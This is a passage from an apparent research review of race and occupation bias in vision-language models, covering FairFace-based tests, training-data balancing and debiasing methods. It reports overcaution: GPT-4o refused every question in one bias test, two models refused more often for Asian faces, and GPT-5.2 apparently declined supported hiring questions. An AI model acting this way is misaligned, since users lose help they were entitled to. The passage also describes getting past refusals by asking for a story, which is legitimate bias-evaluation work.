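| PATA | ViT-L/14 | 2.18 | 4.64 |

Race skew rose in three cases and fell in one. The tests also covered words for warmth, such as "trustworthy", and for power, such as "powerful", along with their opposites. With these included, race skew rose in seven of 12 comparisons and fell in five. On FairFace alone, it fell in four of six.

The overall rate of crime labels on FairFace hardly changed, going from 6% to 5% of faces in the smaller model and staying at 3% in the larger one. But Birhane's group found a large increase for Black men with the same ViT-L/14 design. The two tests used different photographs and lists of labels, so the large effect in one of them is weak evidence that scale has this effect in general.

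Al Sahili and colleagues also describe their FairFace images as balanced, with about 782 for each combination of race and gender. This can't be right, because they used the whole validation set of 10,954 images, which contains only 1,209 Middle Eastern faces across both genders. The error has little effect on the gaps, which compare rates within groups, but the figures for the smaller groups are less precise than the description implies.

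None of these comparisons tests occupations. The ranking studies offer only indirect evidence, which doesn't suggest that race skew grows with the size of the training set. Of the four models Hamidieh and colleagues tested, the one trained on LAION-2B had the least race skew. In the healthcare study, the two models trained on LAION-2B had the most and the fewest roles led by Indian faces, and the two trained on 400 million pairs fell in between. The models also differed in encoder size and data source, so a clean test would rank the same faces for the same jobs using models that differ only in the amount of training data.

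The results are different for accuracy. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on two tasks in which a misleading clue can cause errors. One task was to recognise blonde hair in celebrity photographs, where few blonde people are men. The other was to tell city cars from country cars, with backgrounds and nearby objects that could point to the wrong answer. The paper measured accuracy on the group where each model did worst.

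Models with larger training sets tended to do better on both tasks, with rank correlations of 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars (1 would mean that the rankings by accuracy and by training set size matched exactly). Filtering the data also seemed to help, since models trained on a filtered set of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on the car task, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. The study did not test race or occupation, and lower error rates in its worst groups don't show that models would associate faces with jobs less strongly.

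### SigLIP 2 and other languages

Both ranking studies tested models that are old by 2026 standards. SigLIP 2 is newer, and its developers tried to weaken its gender associations, which makes it an interesting case for race. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (December 2025 version) tested it on FairFace and PATA in ten languages, alongside three multilingual versions of CLIP. SigLIP 2 had less skew for words about warmth and power, but it kept the crime associations found in English. It amplified them in Xhosa, which has few captions for training. The test did not include occupations, so it does not show whether SigLIP 2 links jobs with race less strongly than older models do.

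An earlier version of the same study, which did not include SigLIP 2, found that the language of the prompt can change the result greatly. On the same FairFace images, NLLB-CLIP, a model that covers 201 languages, had a race gap for crime of 0.13 in Spanish, 2.58 in English and 17.27 in Finnish.

Some of these differences may come from poor wording, because the researchers had an OpenAI model translate the prompts and checked only a few of the translations. The paper also labels its results inconsistently. The English figure of 2.58 appears as a race gap for crime in one table, as a gender gap for power in another, and as a gender gap for crime in the text.

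## How models that write answers assign jobs to faces

Chatbots that accept pictures take one picture at a time with a question and write an answer. Because a chatbot does not rank the faces, it can call all of them surgeons or none, and ordinary faces count as much in the results as the extreme ones that fill a top 100. The answer also depends on how the researcher words the question, much as CLIP's labels depended on the list of options it was given. Unlike CLIP, a chatbot can also decline to answer.

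### Thirty-two labels and an instruction to choose

Desai and colleagues ran their occupation test on 420 FairFace faces, 30 for each combination of race and gender. They left out people under 20, who are more likely to be students. The 32 labels included "Engineer", "Nurse", "Homemaker", "Social Worker", "Business Owner" and "Criminal".

The researchers tested five open models: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-VL in two sizes (3B and 7B) and LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes (7B and 13B). Sizes are in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. They showed each model every face with three prompts, asking for one label, one label with a reason, or the three best labels with a reason. In all three, they told the model to choose "despite the limited context".

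Desai and colleagues added the third prompt because models limited to one label often gave the same job to most faces. They suggest that the models had learned to prefer certain answers, whatever the picture. Asking the question without a picture is one way to measure such a preference, as *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) did in a study of gender, but Desai and colleagues do not report this check. The preference alone could not create a race difference, because every face came with the same text. But it could hide one, because if a model answers "Photographer" for nearly everybody, few answers can differ between groups.

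The models chose "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" more often for women, and "Business Owner" and "Criminal" more often for men. Indian women received the first two labels more often than women of any other race. This agrees with OpenCLIP's ranking for "homemaker" in the study by Hamidieh and colleagues. The agreement makes a chance result less likely, but both tests used FairFace, so something about its photographs of Indian women could have influenced both.

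Asking for a reason lowered the highest counts for "Homemaker", "Business Owner" and "Criminal". The highest count for "Social Worker" rose, and the overall skew stayed much the same.

There is very little evidence on "Criminal". According to the paper's supplement, the five models chose it 8 times without reasons and 5 times with them. Each prompt produced 2,100 answers, so 8 is about 0.4% of them and less than one per race and gender group. The main paper describes the same figures as peaks, so they could instead be the counts for the group with the most, out of 150 answers. Either way, the drop could easily be due to chance. If 13 answers were split at random between two prompts, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would occur 58% of the time.

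The models may also have chosen some of these labels because nothing else on the list fit. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B chose "Criminal" for a man in a turban, partly because, by its explanation, his clothing and expression did not fit any other profession listed. Linking a turban with crime is a harmful stereotype, but the model might not have chosen the label if it could have answered "none of these". Similarly, CLIP gave children fewer animal and crime labels once "child" was an option.

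### What the stated reasons can show

Qwen-2.5-VL-3B selected "Engineer" for one smiling man, with the explanation that his smile suggested a friendly and confident professional. It selected "Homemaker" for one smiling woman, and its explanation again cited the smile. Since both people were smiling, the smile can't explain why the answers differed. Gender is the obvious candidate, although photographs of two different people differ in many other ways.

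Desai and colleagues conclude that such reasons are probably rationalisations of answers that the models had reached in some other way. The format of their prompts supports this more strongly than they point out. The models had to write the label before the reason, and since they produce text in order, the written reason could not have influenced the label. The experiment therefore tests the effect of telling a model that it must justify its answer, not the effect of reasoning before answering. Asking for the reason first might give different results.

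A model's stated reason can be evidence of an association even if it did not cause the answer. Shown a woman with a bindi (a mark worn on the forehead), LLaVA-1.5-13B listed "Teacher", "Homemaker" and "Data Analyst". Its answer described the first two as "common occupations for women in Indian households". For another person, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B listed "Engineer", "Scientist" and "Data Analyst", and its stated reason was that South Asian descent is common in those fields. Both answers state the stereotype openly. Stereotyping is harder to detect in the smiling examples, because each reason looks harmless unless compared with the other.

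Counting how often models mention race would miss some of its influence, because an answer about a White face could depend on race just as much without mentioning it. The models often used terms such as "Indian", "Middle Eastern" and "African American", but rarely used comparable terms for other groups. This resembles the markedness that Wolfe and Caliskan found in CLIP.

Desai and colleagues also suggest that larger models give more coherent reasons. Their supplement illustrates this with the five models' answers for one face, which is too little to establish a trend, especially because the models come from three families.

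### When models decline to answer

In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro, LLaMA-3.2-Vision and LLaVA-v1.6. Instead of FairFace, they used a balanced set of 700 photographs they collected from Google Images, with ten for every combination of five races, two genders and seven occupations, such as nurse, firefighter and chief executive.

Huang and colleagues asked direct questions about income, education, politics and religion, but not occupation. Each model received 2,800 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4V refused 99.7% of them, GPT-4o all of them, and Gemini 98.8%. The researchers counted refusals as unbiased responses.

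The refusals depended on the form of the question. All three models answered when the researchers showed them two people and asked whether one was more educated or earned more than the other. When the researchers disguised the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4V and Gemini answered those too, but GPT-4o still refused every one. The VisBias results fit well with OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's safety, which described the model's refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect".

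Huang and colleagues also asked for 16 descriptions of each photograph. "Doctor" was among the words most typical of men in descriptions by Gemini and LLaVA, and "nurse" was among the words most typical of women in descriptions by Midjourney, an image generator that can also describe pictures. The photographs showed equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses, so these differences are good evidence of a gender association.

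The race results are much harder to interpret. Words typical of White people included "pasta" and "seafood" and, for Gemini, the surname of the basketball player Dirk Nowitzki. These words probably reflect which photographs the searches returned. FairFace's narrow crops avoid some of this problem by showing little besides the face.

A final task in VisBias had models fill in personal information forms with details such as race, religion and occupation. It produced some of the strongest associations in the study, but the images contained partly completed forms and no faces, so the task doesn't measure how models assign jobs to people from their appearance.

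### Offering "Cannot tell" as an answer

Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, treated declining to answer as correct when a face holds no relevant evidence. They used 1,505 photographs of adults from UTKFace, not FairFace. The sample is not balanced by race, with 622 White faces, 353 Black, 276 Indian, 171 Asian and 83 categorised as "Other". Eight models answered 69 questions about each face, 38 of them multiple-choice, on hiring, law and healthcare.

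Four of the hiring questions asked the models to guess a job or role. One offered five kinds of work, such as engineering and teaching. The others asked whether the person was more likely to be a nurse or a doctor, a pilot or a flight attendant, and a student or a professor. Every question also offered "Cannot tell", which was always the correct answer. On average, the models picked a job or role anyway about 30% of the time.

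The next table covers all three subjects. "Sound answers" are correct answers to the multiple-choice questions. "Unsupported guesses" are the share of answers other than "Cannot tell" to questions about a role or condition, such as job or health, that a face cannot settle. The last column gives the largest difference in that share between any two groups by race, gender or age, in percentage points:

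| Model | Sound answers | Unsupported guesses | Largest gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 7.1 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 13.1% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 31.9% | 8.1 |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 30.6% | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 82.2% | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 0.7 |

Llama-3.2-Vision had the smallest gap between groups because it guessed a job for almost everyone. Khazaie and colleagues use this result to argue that equal treatment is not enough, since a model can treat all groups alike and still make claims that no photograph supports.

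The FairLens gap has another limitation that matters more for race and occupation. It compares only how often a model guesses, so a model that called every White person a doctor and every Black person a nurse would have a gap of zero. The study's other comparison between groups leaves out the job questions because it uses only adverse answers, and the study counts no job answer as adverse. FairLens is therefore strong evidence that many models guess jobs from faces, but its main scores cannot show which jobs they link with which race.

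The study's comparisons of adverse answers also need care when the rates are low. On healthcare questions, InternVL3 gave adverse answers, such as "Sick", in 0.9% of its answers about Black faces and 0.1% of those about Asian faces, a ratio of nine to one. With 171 Asian faces and six relevant questions, 0.1% is about one answer, so one more adverse answer would have roughly halved the ratio.

### Is declining the right answer?

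When a picture shows only a cropped face, declining to name a job is the most accurate answer, because nothing in the picture shows what the person does. But a rule against ever naming a job would be too strict. One FairFace photograph in the study by Desai and colleagues shows a person speaking into a microphone, which makes "musician" a reasonable guess that doesn't depend on race.

Models can also be too cautious when the text supplies the evidence. Most of the hiring questions in FairLens stated that the candidate was qualified and asked, for example, whether to offer an interview. GPT-5.2 gave sound answers to 67.4% of the hiring questions, compared with 98.4% for InternVL3. Since GPT-5.2 seldom made unsupported guesses, most of its errors were probably on questions that supplied the evidence. It may have declined to judge the candidates, which would count as an error because the study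 marks any reply that fits none of the options as wrong.

Forcing a model to choose an answer, with no option to decline, can have a large effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which appears in both studies, made unsupported guesses only 13.1% of the time in FairLens, where it could answer "Cannot tell". Desai and colleagues gave it no such option and told it to choose anyway. Their counts therefore show which jobs a model picks when it has to choose, but not how often it would guess a stranger's job in ordinary use.

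Forced choice is still useful because it can reveal a slight lean towards one job that would go unnoticed if the model usually declined, and because a real user can also tell a chatbot to just guess. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) goes further and makes models name a salary in dollars. Forced answers become misleading when researchers report them as if the models had been able to decline.

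### Avoiding refusals by asking for a story

Models now refuse questions often enough to undermine older tests. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) took 300 prompts from each of four existing tests, which ask about traits such as occupation and personality. They counted answers such as "Unsure" as refusals. Depending on the test, GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%. Open models also refused, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B, at rates of 35% to 94%.

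In their alternative, they attached a FairFace photograph as if it showed the user, then asked for a short story about an imaginary person with a job, an education and a family, rather than asking about the person in the picture. They tested 20 models, using 500 photographs per race group with the same mix of genders and ages in each group. No model refused in their sample.

If the user's race made no difference, each job should appear equally often in stories for all seven groups. Hirota and colleagues scored each job by how far its distribution departs from that:

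$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1-\frac{1}{7}}\times\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g=1}^{7}\left|p_g-\frac{1}{7}\right|$$

p_g is the share of the job's appearances that come from stories for group g. The score is 0 for an even spread and 100 if every appearance comes from one group. The average score across jobs was 25 for GPT-5, 23 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30 for GPT-4o. The open models ranged from 28 to 43.

These averages are hard to interpret because rare jobs score high by chance. A job that appears in only one story always scores 100. If a job appears 20 times and race has no effect, its expected score is about 25, the same as GPT-5's average. With 100 appearances, it is about 11. Hirota and colleagues do not report the average expected by chance, so GPT-5's average is not clear evidence of race bias. A model whose stories contain more varied jobs would also tend to score higher, even if the photograph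 had no effect on its output.

Health workers also appeared more often in stories for Black users, and lawyers more often in stories for White users. Testing the common jobs separately would be more convincing than averaging over all of them. Even then, the test would measure how a user's appearance affects a story, which is not quite the same as measuring which job a model would assign to the face.

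Still, the method shows why a refusal is weak evidence that a model has no association. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found a similar inconsistency with computer-generated faces. The two models it tested, from OpenAI and Google, consistently refused to judge from a single picture whether someone was gay or straight. But both models complied when asked to sketch the person as a character in a novel, including a profession. For a picture edited to look "Hispanic" and "gay", the sketch described an environmentalist and community organiser called Javier.

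### When refusal depends on race

Refusals can themselves differ by race. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, asked six models to describe people and their likely personalities, without asking about jobs. Four of the models refused at most 2.2% of the questions for any group. The other two refused far more often, and did so unevenly:

| Group shown | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---:|---:|
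| Asian | 50.8% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 41.4% | 60.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 37.5% | 49.1% |
| White | 36.6% | 58.3% |
| Black | 35.4% | 54.4% |

A user who wants photographs described, perhaps because of poor eyesight, would get less help from these models when the pictures show Asian people. Huang and colleagues count a refusal as unbiased, so their method would not detect this difference.

The rates come from computer-generated pictures, ten for each group. Liao and colleagues asked ten questions about each picture and repeated each question ten times, so the 1,000 answers per group cover only ten faces. A few unusual pictures could account for much of a 15-point gap. Liao and colleagues report that the gaps persisted with real photographs from FairFace, but they again used ten per group and do not give the rates.

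Repeating each question was sensible because the same request can get different responses. When Datta and colleagues sent each face-editing request five times, OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. It refused more often when asked to make someone look Asian or Hispanic than when asked to make them look Black or White.

Unequal refusal can also distort the results of a job test. Suppose a model is shown 100 faces from each of two groups and labels 13 people in each group as doctors. It refuses to answer for 50 faces in the first group and 35 in the second. The "doctor" rate is 13% of all faces in both groups. But if the researchers discard the refusals, the rates become 13 out of 50 and 13 out of 65, or 26% and 20%, and the model appears to favour the first group. Reporting refusals separately for each race, and giving job rates both with and without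 them, would let readers see whether a gap comes from discarding unequal numbers of refusals.

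## Why balanced test faces do not make a model neutral

A model's associations are stored in its weights, the numbers inside its encoders that training adjusts. Testing a trained model on balanced faces doesn't change its weights, so the test can reveal an association but can't weaken it.

### A toy model with two groups

Suppose a model represents each face and phrase as a vector with two entries, scaled to length 1. The faces in group A average (0.9, 0.2), those in group B average (0.9, −0.2), and the word "surgeon" is at (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so we can find a group's average similarity with "surgeon" by applying the same sum to the group's average vector. This gives 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84 for group A and 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.60 for group B.

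If t is the text embedding and μ is a group's average face, the gap is

$$t\cdot(\mu_A-\mu_B) = 0.84 - 0.60 = 0.24$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries and the gaps are much smaller, but the formula is the same. It does not include the number of faces in each group, so adding faces from group B only makes the estimate of that group's average more precise.

The gap disappears only if the vector for "surgeon" is at right angles to the difference between the two averages. The averages can still differ. For gender they have to differ, because a model that could not tell men from women would also confuse "mother" with "father" in a caption, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out.

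The make-up of the pool does affect what a search returns. Suppose 20% of group A's faces and 5% of group B's score above some cut-off for "surgeon":

| Faces in the pool | A faces above the cut-off | B faces above the cut-off | A's share of the results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 A, 900 B | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 200 A, 800 B | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 500 A, 500 B | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| 900 A, 100 B | 180 | 5 | 97% |

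The model is the same in every row, and an A face is always four times as likely to pass as a B face. This ratio is easy to see with the balanced pool. With 200 A faces and 800 B faces, equal numbers of each pass, which hides the ratio. Equal results therefore don't prove that the model is neutral unless the pool was balanced too.

### Tracing the associations to training data

If training creates the associations, the training data should contain matching patterns. This is hard to check because web collections don't record who appears in their pictures. Girrbach and colleagues added that information to LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs used to train several OpenCLIP models. Software found 277 million people in the roughly 376 million pictures they had copies of, and 200 million of those people appeared large enough in the picture to label.

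For race, Girrbach and colleagues had three vision-language models label a sample of the pictures, then trained a classifier on those where all three agreed and ran it on the whole collection. The classifier uses FairFace's seven groups, with "South Asian" in place of "Indian", plus an "unclear" category. Two people also labelled 648 pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with the classifier at 0.64 and with each other at 0.65. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement on perceived race was only moderate in both cases.

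The classifier labelled more than half of the people as unclear and about 28% as White, roughly four times as many as it labelled as Black, the next largest group.

Girrbach and colleagues then looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest". They compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the collection:

| Perceived race | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
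|---|---:|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means the Middle Eastern share was about three times its usual size. White people would still outnumber Black people in these pictures by about two to one, because the collection has four White people for every Black person. The figures also don't measure how often the people pictured are accused of a crime, since someone in a picture captioned "arrest" could be a police officer or a bystander.

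The White figure is relevant to the 2021 forced-choice test, in which CLIP gave crime labels to White faces most often. If White people appear with crime words less often than expected, a strong learned link with crime is unlikely to explain that result, and a weak "white" label is a better explanation. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI trained CLIP on a private collection that may differ from LAION-400M.

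The study's closest evidence on occupations is a list of the topics most typical of each race and gender. "Management" is on the list for White men, "work/labour" for Southeast Asian men and "military" for Middle Eastern men. But these topics come from descriptions that another vision-language model wrote for each person, so they may contain that model's stereotypes. CLIP-type models trained on the original captions, not on these descriptions.

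### A link for gender but no clear result for race

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether patterns in the data predict patterns in the models. For each of 2,261 social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women among pictures whose captions contained the word, excluding pictures that showed both men and women. They then measured how much more closely a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M matched the word with pictures of women than with pictures of men. This measure is the gap from the toy model divided by the standard deviation, so it is the same kind of score as C-ASC.

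A straight-line fit to the results explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in the model's gender bias, depending on which photographs Girrbach and colleagues used to measure it. The fit was best, at 71%, with photographs from LAION-400M itself. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, the fit explained 63% and 64%. The researchers summarize these results as 60% to 70%.

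These percentages describe differences in bias between words, so they do not mean that the data caused 60% to 70% of the bias for a single word such as "nurse". They also do not show whether a model copies or exaggerates the imbalance in its data, because a straight line can fit equally well in both cases. Retraining a model on altered data would give stronger evidence of cause than a correlation does.

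The matching analysis for race was inconclusive because, according to Girrbach and colleagues, too few captions paired the words with people who were not White. A word needed only 100 captions to enter the gender analysis. If each of those captions came with a picture of one person, about seven of the people would be Black, and chance alone would typically change that number by two or three. The numbers for Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people would be even smaller.

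The evidence on race and occupation has a large gap. Training data is the most plausible source of the race associations, given what Ghate and colleagues found about bias in CLIP models, but the best study of how word pairings carry over into models could not confirm the link for race. That study examined LAION-400M, which none of the four models tested by Siddiqui and colleagues trained on, so it also can't explain why Indian faces came first for so many medical roles in their results.

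### Equal groups with uneven pairings

A developer might try to solve the problem by training on equal numbers of people from each group. This would not be enough, because an association depends on how often each group appears with each word. The table shows three made-up training sets:

| Training set | Pictures of A | Pictures of B | "Surgeon" with A | "Surgeon" with B | Rate for A | Rate for B |
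|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal groups, uneven pairing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 8% | 2% |
| Unequal groups, even pairing | 1,600 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| Equal groups, even pairing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 5% | 5% |

The first two sets contain the same surgeons, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. The groups are equal in size in the first set, so knowing that someone is a surgeon helps predict their group. It doesn't help in the second set, where group A also makes up 80% of all the pictures. A model trained on the first set could learn to link surgeons with group A, while one trained on the second might treat group A as the default kind of person.

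Balancing every pairing of group and role takes far more work than balancing the groups alone. FairFace's seven races and the 33 healthcare roles make 231 pairings, or 462 if gender is included. Many would be rare in web data, so the developer would have to discard most pictures of the common pairings or repeat the few pictures of the rare ones.

Even then, a word can become associated with one group indirectly. Suppose "surgeon" appears equally often with both groups, but "hospital" appears mostly with group A. Because the two words often appear in the same captions, training tends to give them similar embeddings, which can associate "surgeon" with group A too. Girrbach and colleagues mention such indirect links as one reason why a straight line does not explain all of the gender bias.

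### What happened when researchers balanced the training data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained models from scratch on balanced data, so their experiments say more about cause than a correlation can. They studied gender and occupation. Their algorithm, called M4, gives each training example a weight q and tries to bring two averages close to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s-\pi)\,] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s-\pi)\,y\,]$$

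Here s is 1 if the example shows or mentions a given group and 0 otherwise, π is the group's target share, and y is 1 if the example involves a given occupation. The first average concerns group sizes, and the second concerns how groups are paired with occupations. In the first training set in the table above, with equal weights and a target of one half, the first average is zero but the second is 0.015, and balancing the groups alone would not change the second.

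The algorithm discarded about 10% of the examples. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then trained CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs each, using three versions of the data. One was unaltered, one was balanced for gender and occupation, and the third was also balanced for "proxies", such as briefcases and computers, that might connect a gender with a job. For example, even if half the pilots in the data are women, a model could still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, which appears more often with men.

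To measure the result on FairFace, they had each model choose between an occupation's name and an empty text for every face. They then averaged the difference between men and women over all the occupations in a set Y:

$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\bigl|\,p(y\mid \text{man})-p(y\mid \text{woman})\,\bigr|$$

If a model gave "nurse" an average probability of 0.3 for men's faces and 0.5 for women's, that occupation would contribute 0.2.

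With unaltered data, longer training made this score worse. Balancing gender and occupation improved it, but balancing proxies as well made it worse than balancing without them, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once. Proxies did reduce the model's tendency to choose "man" over "woman" for pictures with no evidence of gender. A developer who balances for proxies may therefore reduce one bias but worsen the other.

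When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched between balanced and unaltered data during training, the model's general preference for "man" depended heavily on which data came last, even if that data made up only 10% of the training. The link between gender and occupation changed gradually, depending on the total time spent training on balanced data. Brief extra training at the end is therefore a poor way to remove occupational associations, and the paper recommends using balanced data from the start.

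The models recognised gender about as well after balancing as before. They became better at classifying objects and worse at matching pictures with captions. Both changes seem to have happened because M4 removed many pictures of people. Standard object tests contain few people, while more than 40% of the pictures in COCO, a common caption-matching test, show people.

Balancing no longer reduced performance when the researchers used better-filtered data and SigLIP, a newer type of model. With balancing, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object recognition test, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the score for finding the right caption in COCO rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. To measure bias, they showed the model one man and one woman and had it pick, for example, the nurse. The table gives the largest difference for any occupation, in percentage points. MIAP consists of everyday scenes rather than cropped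 faces.

| Test pictures | Unaltered data | Balanced data |
|---|---:|---:|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, a difference of 38.8 points means the model picked one gender about 69% of the time for its most skewed occupation. After balancing, the figure fell to about 65%, which is an improvement, but most of the skew remained.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give a theoretical reason to expect such results. They found that balancing often changes other relationships in the data along with the unwanted dependency, and that it can interfere with other methods of reducing bias. They advise developers to work out which factors cause which before balancing the data.

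### Balancing and scale since 2024

*SigLIP 2* applied the filters from *CLIP the Bias* to a collection of 10 billion images. The filters targeted both the general preference for men and the links between gender and occupation. The large improvement it reported concerns only the general preference. Its fairness tests did not measure occupational links, which were the harder problem in the earlier experiments. *SigLIP 2* also changed several other parts of the training, so the filters may not account for all of the improvement.

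Adding more data without balancing it does not seem to help. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained SigLIP models on collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so training repeated each pair in the smaller collections many times. The comparison therefore separates the effect of more varied data fairly well from the effect of more training.

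One study used FairFace to test how strongly models associate gender with five pairs of occupations, including nurse and doctor, secretary and manager, and housekeeper and homeowner. In the largest model, increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs did not reduce the association. That model scored "male" above "female" for 85.0% of random pictures when trained on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% when trained on 100 billion. The extra data did narrow accuracy gaps between world regions in all three model sizes.

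Filtering for quality does not balance a dataset. A filter that keeps pictures closely matching their captions, for example, can still leave unequal numbers of male and female surgeons. The evidence on the effects of filtering is mixed. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on carefully filtered data were less affected by misleading backgrounds. Wang and colleagues, working with 100 billion image-text pairs, found that quality filters can hurt fairness and reduce the variety of cultures in the data.

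Using a larger model does not reliably reduce bias either. Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in the size of the image encoder. On average, the larger ones were 2.6 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2 points less accurate for the worst-off group on the car task, although the car results varied widely. Ghate and colleagues found that CLIP models that perform better on ordinary tasks are often more biased, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Developers who select models only for performance could therefore end up with more biased ones.

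None of these experiments balanced race against occupation. Their results for gender suggest that doing so would reduce the associations without removing them. Race would be harder to balance, though, because its labels are less reliable and many combinations of race and occupation are rare.

### When FairFace becomes training data

Researchers also use FairFace to change models. They may train a model further on its faces, or use the faces to find directions in the embeddings that encode race or gender and then weaken those directions. Testing the changed model on the same faces does not give independent evidence that the method works.

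In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) re-examined FairCLIP, a method that trains CLIP further while penalising differences between groups in how closely images match their texts. They trained on 11,000 FairFace images, each paired with a sentence giving the person's age, race and gender, and tested gender classification on the separate validation set of 10,954 images. The penalty reduced the differences it targeted, but the results on FairFace and on a set of medical images did not support the original claim that the method makes CLIP fairer.

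Their experiment also shows that researchers can overestimate FairFace's balance. They describe the 126 combinations of age, race and gender as equally distributed, but if they drew their sample at random from the training images, it would contain about 377 White women in their twenties and about three Middle Eastern women over 70.

Testing a correction on separate FairFace images is a sensible but partial precaution, because the training and validation images share the same sources, cropping method and labelling process. A correction could adapt to these shared features and work on new FairFace faces, but work less well on ordinary photographs. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) used FairFace to find features linked with social groups inside a model. It reports better results with data that more closely resemble FairFace, which is some sign of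 this problem.

The same paper shows how test scores can influence a method's design. Its correction has an adjustable strength. At full strength on image embeddings, the correction lowered the bias score on FairFace from 18.8 to 10.6, but it also lowered the model's score on an object-recognition test from 99.5 to 59.1. At half strength, the two scores were 15.2 and 98.5. A researcher who picks the best compromise from results like these has used FairFace to tune the method, even if the model never trained on the test faces.

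Picking the best version also exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that are all equally biased, and chance typically shifts each measured score by two points. The best of the 20 will usually look almost four points better than it really is. Bakker and colleagues found this kind of problem in the original FairCLIP code, which chose among model versions by their test set results.

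A method can depend on group labels in this way without training on them. Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) present *FairerCLIP*, a method that can work without labels by using CLIP's own guesses about each picture. In their experiments, they kept labels for attributes such as sex out of training but assumed they were available for validation. They tested the method on several datasets, including FairFace and the Chicago Face Database, so its success is less likely to depend on one collection.

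*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) used UTKFace to identify the directions linked with race in its main experiments, and FairFace in a further experiment. The method reduced race skew with both datasets, so it does not depend entirely on which faces are used to identify the directions.

Other face datasets have the same problem. *IndicFairFace* (2026) introduces 7,200 pictures of Indian people, balanced by state and gender, and uses them both to audit models and to debias them. With any such dataset, a convincing test of a debiased model needs faces from a different source and job titles that were not used in the debiasing. It should also cover attributes that the method did not target, since of the four models Hamidieh and colleagues tested, the gender-debiased one had the most race skew.

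Developers may have unintentionally trained some models on FairFace's photographs. Sarridis and colleagues list YFCC-15M among the training sets for public CLIP-type models. YFCC-15M is a subset of YFCC-100M, the Flickr collection from which Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of FairFace's faces. A model trained on YFCC-15M may therefore have learned from some of the original pictures and the text their owners wrote about them.

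## What race balance leaves uncontrolled in the images

Researchers who use FairFace often assume that a cropped face gives a model nothing to respond to except race, gender and age. Desai and colleagues state this most directly, writing that any stereotypical associations must be due to the model's "own inherent biases" because the crops lack context. Siddiqui and colleagues make a similar assumption when they call the associations in their healthcare test "intrinsic".

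Balancing a dataset on race equalises the number of faces in each group, but not the other features of the photographs. Collars, smiles or sharp focus may be more common in one group's photographs, and a model could respond to these as well as to race.

### Gender and age

Suppose a probe set has seven race groups of equal size, one of them two-thirds male and the others half male. A model picks only men for "pilot" and ignores race completely. The share of its results that comes from the first group is

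$$\frac{2/3}{2/3 + 6\times 1/2} \approx 0.182$$

The group gets 18.2% of the places instead of 14.3%, although the model does not associate race with pilots. For a job where the model picks only women, the same group would get 10%.

FairFace's Middle Eastern group, which is 69% male, closely resembles this invented one. The table uses counts from Krishnan and colleagues to show what a model would return if it ignored race and picked only male or only female faces. For the last two columns, the researcher first draws the same number of faces at random from each race.

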